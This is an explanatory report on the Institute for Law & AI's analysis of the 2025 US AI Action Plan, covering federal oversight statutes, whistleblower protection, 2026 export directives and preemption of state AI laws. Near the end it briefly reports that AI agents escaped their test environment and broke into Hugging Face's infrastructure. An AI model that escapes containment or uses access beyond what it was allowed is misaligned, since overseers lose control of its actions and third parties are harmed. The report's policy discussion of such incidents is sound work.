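# The Institute for Law &amp; AI and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

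## The government's request for comments and the record of LawAI's response

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that studies the legal questions AI raises and advises policymakers on them. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is the second Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. The White House (2025) published it on 23 July 2025, after asking the public what it should include. LawAI's work and the Plan overlap on three matters: the federal government's legal tools for overseeing advanced AI, the fate of state AI laws, and liability for harm that AI causes.

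Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by specifying in a statute which kinds of state law it displaces. Courts also sometimes find that a federal scheme is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate in a field. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, gives examples of both in his essay *AI Federalism* (2025). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. Many other state laws on airplanes and nuclear power survived.

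Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for wrongfully harming others. Injured people enforce it through lawsuits. Negligence cases depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on how AI developers manage risk, US courts judge this by what practice is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight.

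### How the Action Plan came about

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, issued in October 2023. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave his staff 180 days to produce an action plan. Trump's science and technology assistant, his "AI and Crypto Czar", and the National Security Advisor led the work.

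On 6 February, NITRD, a coordinating office for federal computing research, issued a request for information (RFI) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). An RFI is a notice inviting public comment before the government writes a policy. In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), officials wrote that they wanted to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, and that the Biden order had hampered it. Anyone who hoped for new duties for AI companies was therefore writing to officials who had already shown that they leaned against them.

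Respondents could address any relevant topic. Officials suggested about twenty, including chips, data centers, open-source development, cybersecurity, intellectual property, export controls, and "risks, regulation and governance." The list did not name liability or the preemption of state law, though both fit under regulation. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that commenters discussed preemption anyway, among other policies such as the use of copyrighted works to train AI.

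Each person or institution could send one response of no more than 15 pages, by email or post, before midnight on 15 March. Respondents had to give their names and include a set statement approving public release. The statement also let the government reuse the contents "without attribution", so the Plan could copy a sentence from a submission without crediting it, which makes influence hard to trace.

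A response to such a request is legally only advice. The National Science Foundation described responding as voluntary and promised only that comments would be "taken into consideration". Under its notice, the government could not treat a response as an offer and accept it to form a contract. Respondents bore their own costs.

They still sent thousands of comments. Mintz reported a first count of 8,755 on 21 March. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, reported in *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that OSTP published the comments on 24 April. The official collection at NITRD holds 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used an AI model to extract the recommendations from every submission and put them into a searchable database.

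Most of the 10,068 comments came from private individuals. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics, and compared these with the finished Plan. The Plan addressed calls for AI education, for investment in data centers and the power grid, and for cooperation between government and industry. It did not address three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The copyright omission is striking because nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had written about copyright. The campaign against "woke AI", which only a few organizations had raised, became a top priority.

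The administration was already promoting data centers and energy projects before the Plan came out and would probably have included those parts anyway, so the matches between the comments and the Plan do not prove that the comments had an effect. The Plan's omissions are better evidence, and they suggest that the number of comments making a request had little influence on whether the Plan included it.

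The Plan runs to 28 pages, in three parts on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counted more than 100 "policy directives" to federal agencies. The word "directives" overstates their legal force. According to the IAPP, the Plan is an advisory document that is not law and has no direct authority over what the government does. The White House worded its items as recommended actions, and in at least one place, on funding for states, it added that agencies should act "consistent with applicable law". An agency that wants to carry out a recommendation therefore needs legal authority from another source, usually a statute.

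The three executive orders Trump signed alongside the Plan do bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. They cover the ideological neutrality of AI models that agencies buy, faster permits for data centers, and exports of American AI. None of them covers state AI laws or liability. As of July 2025, the White House had only made recommendations to federal agencies on those subjects.

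### LawAI and its work

LawAI is a small organization with a wide remit. According to its own account, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it began at Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the Legal Priorities Project to identify the areas where legal research could have the most impact. The group studied pandemic preparedness, the design of institutions and other topics before concluding that AI mattered most and dropping the rest. Winter, now an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge, is still the director. Cullen O'Keefe, who previously led a policy team at OpenAI, directs research, and Mackenzie Arnold heads US policy. The institute has hubs in Washington and Cambridge and no party affiliation.

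LawAI divides its work among three teams. One studies European Union law. Another, Legal Frontiers, develops longer-range ideas such as "law-following AI", meaning AI systems designed to refuse illegal actions. The third, US Law and Policy, is the team whose subjects overlap with the Action Plan's. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes that team's three workstreams.

The first topic is institutions and procedures. Because it is hard to predict what AI systems will be able to do in a few years or what problems they will cause, LawAI concentrates on whether regulators will be equipped to respond. It asks what powers agencies already have to make rules, gather information, check compliance and enforce the law, what further powers would help, and how the government could create them.

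A second workstream deals with compute, the specialized hardware that developers use to build and run advanced models. LawAI considers compute promising to regulate because few companies make it and because officials can detect it, count it and deny access to it more easily than they can data or algorithms. The research looks at thresholds, which limit rules to models that use more than a certain amount of computing, and at ways to measure that use that companies cannot easily dodge.

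The third is liability and insurance. Regulation usually imposes requirements in advance, whereas liability makes someone pay after harm occurs. LawAI sees an advantage in waiting, because the remedy can then fit what happened. But the prospect of paying also affects behavior beforehand, for instance by encouraging professional standards and safety procedures. The team wants to know what existing liability law and insurance markets will do well if left alone, and where they will leave gaps.

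Preemption took up much of the team's time in 2025, although it is not one of the team's workstreams. Congress was debating a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for several years, until the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. LawAI briefed congressional staff on the proposal and says it became a "go-to advisor" on it in June. It also drafts model legislation and reviews proposed policies for state and federal legislatures.

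LawAI's general outlook is clearer than its position on any single bill. Winter and Bullock call it "radical optionality", and LawAI made it the theme of its work for 2026. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. This differs somewhat from the position of those who want strict rules at once. It also conflicts with the view that the government can safely wait until the risks are clear, because Winter and Bullock think the necessary capacity takes years to build.

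LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff, and grew from 20 to 28 staff members over the year. The money came from foundations and individual donors. LawAI presents philanthropic funding as a way to stay free of commercial and political influence, but does not name the donors in its account of the year's finances, so readers of the annual report largely have to trust this claim.

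It is safest to attribute views published by LawAI to their individual authors rather than to the institute. Its researchers often publish under their own names, sometimes with an explicit disclaimer, and the institute does not require them to agree. An essay on automated compliance on the LawAI blog has two authors who say they are generally on opposing sides of the regulation debate, with one favoring significant intervention and the other a more hands-off approach for now. Another essay on the blog, about insurance, is by an employee of a start-up that sells coverage for AI risks.

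### What LawAI filed

No LawAI response to the February request is known. Searches by name among the response files the government published, and on LawAI's own website, found none.

Two organizations whose names are easy to confuse with LawAI's did respond. The International Center for Law & Economics' director of innovation policy submitted a 12-page response dated 14 March, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonpartisan research nonprofit, submitted a filing of the same date that gives a fair idea of what a think tank could cover in 15 pages. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for security and reliability standards for American AI, stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and an AI center at the federal standards agency, NIST, to evaluate new systems. It also asked the government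 to build its capacity early to keep its options open, an idea close to LawAI's own. Neither filing is evidence of what LawAI would have written.

In a separate request on 26 September 2025, OSTP asked the public for examples of federal rules, guidance, forms and procedures that might "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI (OSTP 2025). Comments were due on regulations.gov by 27 October, under docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) responded again, citing its March comments. Searches also find responses from other groups, but none from LawAI.

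The US policy section of LawAI's annual report for the year describes feedback that its staff gave to a California working group on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but does not mention a filing with OSTP. LawAI would presumably have wanted to report comments to the White House as well, so the omission also makes a filing less likely.

The lack of a record does not rule out a response from LawAI. An annual report covers only some of an organization's work, and the government said only that it "may" post responses online. NITRD also removed some submissions before publishing the collection. A LawAI researcher could also have responded in a personal capacity, and a search for the institute's name might miss that response. The California comments, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), for example, include a note that the opinions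 are those of the four named authors and do not reflect the institute's views, despite the title.

Timing may also have mattered, though this is a guess. The California group released its draft on 18 March, three days after the federal deadline, and the LawAI researchers sent their comments on 8 April. A small team with a few weeks available may have preferred criticizing a draft line by line to answering the federal government's open-ended request.

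People at LawAI did comment on the Plan after its release. In October 2025, Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow, gave a lecture on presidential power that the LawAI blog later published. He cited the Plan's goal of technological "dominance" as a product of rivalry with China, and warned that presidents could use that rivalry to justify concentrating control of AI in the executive branch. Bullock was more favorable in *AI Federalism*, published that November, four months after the Plan. He called a series of the Plan's security measures "crucial priorities", including government testing of frontier models and better preparation for AI incidents.

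## Legal tools for federal oversight of advanced AI

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), published a year before the Plan, five LawAI researchers surveyed the statutes that the federal government could use to oversee advanced AI. They considered a demanding system in which the government would track and license both the chips that developers need and the training of frontier models, and would also license the models' release. They asked how much of this a president could do without a new law, and concluded that existing powers would not support the whole system. They added that presidents should almost never create such an important licensing regime without Congress.

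The paper covers eleven groups of legal powers, ranked by how useful they appeared. Parts of it are out of date because the Biden administration policies it discusses are no longer in effect, but most of the statutes remain in force.

### What existing statutes allow

The Defense Production Act was first on the list. Congress passed it during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs, and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include many kinds of emergency. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", a power that the Commerce Department exercises on the president's behalf. The Biden administration apparently relied on this power in Executive Order 14110, which required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights (the learned numbers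 that make up a model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Section 705 lets the government collect information but not stop a release, and even Biden's use of it to require reports was controversial. A Mercatus Center paper argued that his order stretched the statute "beyond its textual and historical purposes". Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the order's legality dubious, but conceded that it used the power in an unusual way. Commerce had mostly run one-off surveys of defense-related industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. The dispute ended when Trump revoked the order. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any later use depends on Congress having renewed it.

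Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies put government contracts ahead of private ones. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, but Bullock and colleagues thought this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the contract power to increase production of masks and ventilators rather than to restrain an industry.

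Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they join a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. AI developers could use it to share safety findings, or to agree on a pace for ever larger training runs, without fear that the government or a customer would sue them for colluding.

Export controls can block the transfer of a product entirely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires licenses for exports of listed goods, software and data. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a particular action without months of public rulemaking, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The chip designer Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 and immediately needed a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia.

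Published material is the large gap in BIS's authority. BIS generally cannot restrict software that anyone may obtain and pass on, so it has little control over a model whose weights are free to download. Trying to stop a developer from publishing weights would raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, courts held that export rules against publishing encryption software were prior restraints, meaning bans on speech before it happens, and struck them down. Bullock and colleagues wrote that the government might have a better case with weights, because weights instruct a computer and no human can read them. They saw few constitutional obstacles to restricting proprietary software that a company keeps to itself.

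The remaining powers are narrower. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency originating at least partly abroad can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president might be able to use this power to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that includes model weights.

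Presidents can also attach conditions to federal contracts, which courts review under a lenient test. Attaching them to grants is harder because Congress controls spending. A developer can avoid such conditions by giving up federal money. The Federal Trade Commission can demand confidential information for industry studies and sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices. Such suits have led to settlements that require outside security audits, but in 2024 Bullock and colleagues saw little sign that the agency wanted to police AI safety.

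### What the Plan adopted

In the Plan, the White House used few of these powers to place duties on AI developers. It mentioned the Defense Production Act once, in reference to Title III, which funds manufacturing. It did not propose a successor to Biden's reporting requirement or any use of section 708.

The White House relied on cooperation instead of compulsory reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing and standards body, is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The White House reasoned that American models are the most advanced, so dangers found in them show what adversaries will soon have. Developers would not have to submit a model for evaluation or withhold one from release after a bad result.

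Bullock (2025) welcomed the evaluations most warmly, listing them first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published on the day of the release. He wrote that giving the government the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against such risks should be a bipartisan priority. The Plan tells agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers but adds no authorities. Funding is also short. In LawAI's annual report, Winter put CAISI's budget at roughly $10 million a year, about a twentieth of the pay package that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher.

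The White House also wanted an "evaluations ecosystem", since the science of measuring what AI systems can do is young. CAISI would publish guidelines for agencies testing their own AI systems and convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would fund secure, realistic settings for testing AI. Regulators would "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could lead to firmer requirements. Bullock also praised these plans, along with CAISI's standard-setting and the proposed research on interpretability and control, which aims to explain why models behave as they do and to control them.

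The plan's only recommendation on laboratory security is that defense, homeland security and intelligence officials, with CAISI, should "collaborate" with leading developers to protect their work from hackers and insiders. The government would also write technical standards for high-security data centers, but those are for military and intelligence use. Bullock welcomed the emphasis on security because he believes AI companies cannot yet stop China from stealing their model weights. If he is right, an offer of help seems a modest response, since a company can decline it or spend less on security than the national interest would justify.

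For incident response, the White House recommended adding AI to the government's existing cybersecurity playbooks, equipping response teams for AI failures, and setting up a center where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats. Agencies should "encourage" the sharing of AI vulnerabilities, but no company would have to report an incident. Bullock liked that this kind of preparation makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation".

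The proposals on export controls are tougher and concern hardware. Commerce would explore using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips are not in countries of concern. It would also work with intelligence officials to find where smugglers divert them, and extend controls to components of chipmaking machines. The White House was prepared to press allies with tariffs if they supplied what America withheld. Bullock supported stricter enforcement as a way to keep the lead over China. The White House wanted to sell AI models to allies and did not propose controlling their export. It described whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

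Bullock's list also includes guidance for courts on fake AI-generated evidence, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. The White House suggested that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration could enable the sandboxes to speed up AI adoption, with participants sharing their data and results openly. Bullock thought the agencies would also benefit by learning how to govern AI in their own fields.

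The conditions that the White House did attach to federal money had purposes other than the safety of frontier models. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The Biden administration had introduced a similar condition. Agencies would also buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Bullock and colleagues had suggested using the same purchasing power to require safety reviews before release.

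Bullock cautioned that the Plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. His commentary lists things he liked about the Plan, so his silence about its gaps does not mean he approved of them.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A government that depends on developers' cooperation learns mainly what they choose to share, but it can also learn from their employees. In May 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks.

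Ordinary whistleblower laws would not have helped many of them, because these laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. LawAI's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. In a routine safety test, a company finds that its new model can easily be manipulated into planning and executing devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. It is unclear whether the company has broken any law, so the employee would probably have no legal recourse.

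The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with colleagues from both parties, would change this. It would bar AI companies from retaliating against workers who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that would let outsiders steal model weights. Workers could not sign these rights away, which would directly address the problem in the OpenAI case.

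The bill would protect workers who raised concerns with the appropriate officials or within the company, but not those who went to a journalist or a watchdog group. It probably would not protect workers who warned of highly speculative future harms either. LawAI considered these limits sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand trade secrets to competitors.

LawAI's main argument for the bill is that it would place little burden on companies. They would have to refrain from punishing whistleblowers, but not file anything, follow prescribed safety practices or delay a product. LawAI cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, as evidence that insiders are useful even to well-informed regulators. The comparison is imperfect, because the prospect of a large reward draws out informants whom protection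 alone might not. Still, the argument about burden is persuasive, and it seems to have worked on politicians who dislike regulation. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's House sponsors, was also the driving force behind the moratorium on state AI laws.

The Plan contains no whistleblower provision. In its passage on laboratory security, insiders appear only as a threat.

### Technical experts for a crisis

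Officials who receive a warning also need people who can act on it. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a joint report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues from LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, describes seven crises that could arise within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, misuse of a model to design biological agents, and a military system failure that sets off an escalation. According to the report, the government has some capable teams, but they are small and overextended, and most of the relevant experts work outside government.

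Hiring AI experts in an emergency would be slow. The law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other outside bodies, and appoint temporary consultants, but recruitment typically takes months, and security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules add to the delay. Conflict-of-interest rules are a particular problem for AI, since many of the people who best understand a failing model will have worked for its developer or own shares in it.

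O'Brien and colleagues made six recommendations. The most distinctive is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts who already hold security clearances and whom the government could call up in a crisis. The others are contracts agreed in advance for rapid activation, faster clearances, new hiring powers, better federal recruiters, and an inventory of the expertise that agencies already have. Section 710 of the Defense Production Act already lets agencies train a reserve of executives for national emergencies, but Bullock and colleagues noted in 2024 that no units were active and that the program had been underfunded and mismanaged since the Cold War. A new corps could easily have the same problems in the years between crises.

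The Plan covers part of this ground. Agencies would recruit researchers and lend one another specialists through a talent exchange, though the exchange would not add to the number of federal experts. The White House planned further ahead for computing power. It wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access in a national emergency, which Title I of the Defense Production Act might already let a president order. There is no equivalent for people, but the idea of a reserve has since found support close to the administration. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) asked Congress for a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" and a special hiring power for AI experts.

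### Voluntary access and export controls in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a formal procedure for the Plan's cooperative approach to testing. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold, according to another firm, Pillsbury. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners. The order gives a central decision to an intelligence agency, whereas CAISI led the evaluations under the Plan.

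The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". A White House social media post, quoted in a King & Spalding client briefing, described government oversight of models as overreach that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over worries that it could hold American companies back competitively.

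There was also a legal reason to keep the scheme voluntary. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the order invokes no statute. Without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, the president could not lawfully have required licenses, and courts would have blocked an attempt. Bullock and colleagues had reached the same conclusion two years earlier.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a statutory power to bar Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. In response, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. The directive cited "national security authorities", but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*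 (2026) noted that the government did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not check which provision Commerce had relied on. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert (2026).

The LawAI memo had described most of the legal elements of this episode: a definition of "export" that covers sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, letters that take effect immediately, and weak constitutional protection for proprietary software. It had also predicted new uses of export controls for AI oversight "in the near future". The episode is harder to reconcile with the Plan, which left release decisions to developers and treated American models as a product to sell to allies.

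On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations that federal officials had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk intelligence firm RANE. RANE thought such limits could help Chinese rivals.

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the voluntary system worked as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had really set up an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI showed this. The left-leaning Center for American Progress (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but had declined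 to publish it.

The critics are right about the incentives. A developer may legally decline to take part, but since June it has known that Commerce can take a model off the market overnight. In one respect this is worse for companies than licensing, because a licensing law would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Axios described the administration's approach as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". The administration can fairly reply that it restricted only a few models and that the Anthropic directive lasted only eighteen days. This gives the industry some reassurance, but only as long as officials continue to show restraint.

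Six weeks before the order, Winter and Bullock argued in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. An export ban is not really one of them. It stops a model from spreading but adds little to the regulatory capacity they want the government to build, because it does not give officials test results, incident reports or staff who can interpret them.

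Such information became more valuable in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 24 August, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on the failures and how policymakers might respond, with a keynote by Representative Suhas Subramanyam. One possible response, requiring companies to report such incidents, would go beyond the Plan, under which agencies would only encourage companies to share what they know about vulnerabilities. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if still in force, might support a reporting rule, but Biden's use of it for AI was contested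 and lasted only until the next president took office. A requirement meant to outlast an administration would have to come from Congress.

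## Federal preemption of state AI laws

States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California's law took effect in January 2026. Many companies would rather follow a single federal standard, and some asked for one when the White House invited comments on its Action Plan.

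### The arguments for national and state rules

OpenAI wanted relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google also asked for preemption. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that legislatures tend to define AI so broadly that ordinary software falls under rules meant for riskier systems. It said that a company operating nationally has to work out which states' laws cover its product and comply with all of them, even if they conflict. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups, so ICLE warned that differing state rules may protect the biggest developers from competition. It wanted federal guidelines that would override contradictory state rules and set minimum transparency standards for each type of AI, without creating a new industry of AI compliance lawyers.

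The argument is most persuasive for rules about how developers build models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state can in practice set the rule for the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, studied how the country divided authority over earlier technologies. It also found the federal case strongest for model development, but considered universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now". Colorado had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but other states had declined to copy it, and Colorado's own leaders were considering revising it.

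Bullock used similar history in *AI Federalism* to argue for leaving states room to regulate AI. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it at first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress did not give a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale power until 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate it. If Congress had banned state laws on electricity early on, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. Bullock expects AI to cause local problems that are just as hard to foresee.

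He accepted that overregulation by states is a legitimate worry, because early rules can be hard to undo, but called it speculative as long as state laws placed no significant burden on developers. One weakness in his historical argument, which he partly acknowledged, is that Congress is more polarized than it was in the 20th century and could take years to displace a bad state law.

### The 2025 moratorium

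The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. Republicans put it in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from such bills, so senators made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. A state that accepted part of a new $500 million for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet, would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

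Senators later shortened the ban to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, existing cases give little guidance on what this phrase would mean for AI, and courts would probably disagree about it. The telecom news site Broadband Breakfast reported that a late version would also have exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

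Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, showed that the ban also put at risk the $42.45 billion the government had already awarded states under the same program, although supporters maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake. One subsection limited the AI condition to money made available after the bill became law, but another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that violated the ban, without specifying that these had to be new funds. The ban covered any state that took any of the $500 million. If such a state later enforced a law that turned out to regulate AI, even by mistake, it could lose its entire broadband award.

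Declining the new money might not have protected a state either. The Commerce Department could already withdraw awards for poor performance, waste or fraud. If it withdrew an award and then granted the money again, the AI condition would apply. A Senate Commerce Committee document disputing the account of its chairman, Ted Cruz, called the provision a "built in backdoor" to the whole $42.45 billion.

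Bullock and Arnold also thought that private companies could probably enforce the ban. Under the bill, no state covered by the ban "may enforce" its AI laws. This prohibition did not depend on a decision by the Commerce Secretary, although some commentators had assumed that the Secretary would decide how strictly to apply it. Nothing in the bill made the loss of funds the only penalty. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and courts have allowed private parties to sue under it to stop states from enforcing preempted laws.

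Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, explained that an AI company that expected a state to sue it could ask a federal court to declare that the moratorium barred the state's law. If the state sued first, the company could use the moratorium as a defense, and a judge could dismiss the case. A state therefore could not rely on Commerce to be lenient.

This was also a problem under the Byrd rule, because the ban had to be a necessary "term or condition" of the spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could qualify, but new legal rights for companies that were not party to the grant could not.

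Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that a court might read the funding clause more narrowly, and they thought amendments could fix both problems. For instance, Congress could make losing the new money the only penalty. Their analysis is good evidence that the bill was riskier for states than its supporters claimed, but most of it would not have applied to a better-drafted moratorium. Bullock's broader objection was that the ban would have covered a huge range of state laws without putting anything in their place.

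### The Action Plan's funding condition

Weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House took a milder approach in the Plan. It recommended that agencies not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with the agency's duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

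Bullock included this passage in his ten highlights because it rejected the "maximalist position" of the moratorium. He found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding for states, so the government would have little to withhold unless it first offered new money. He was also doubtful about the FCC, whose authority concerns telecommunications. Any broad attempt to preempt AI laws would probably have to go through public rulemaking and then survive lawsuits from states.

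Critics found the funding condition dangerously vague. The White House did not define "burdensome", so state legislators could not know in advance whether a bill would cost their state money. Such a threat can discourage legislation even if no agency carries it out. Bullock's reassurance also depended on a narrow reading of "AI-related". The administration was free to choose a wider one, and did so in December when it linked AI laws to broadband money.

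### The executive order on state AI laws

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order against those laws leaked around the same time. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock 2025) analyzed the draft within a day or so. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was almost the same in substance as the draft, and Bullock updated the analysis.

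Trump told federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, new federal standards and the loss of grants. He did not try to preempt state law by order, which a president generally cannot do. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point about presidential power in a social media post quoted by LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet.

An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department was to bring the lawsuits. One of its theories was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that trade even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had proposed using this doctrine, known as the dormant commerce clause, against state AI laws.

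Bullock expected the theory to fail against the best-known of these laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally do not violate the doctrine unless they purposely favor local businesses over outsiders. Supporters of the theory prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court asked whether the burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. But it noted that the Arizona rule had nothing to do with safety, a traditional subject for states. To strike down New York's AI law under *Pike*, a judge would have to conclude that it does little for safety, overruling the state legislature's judgment.

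In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) also found that the theories for preempting state AI laws through federal agencies were weak. Trump asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace state ones. But AI is not a telecommunications service, and even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, called using the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

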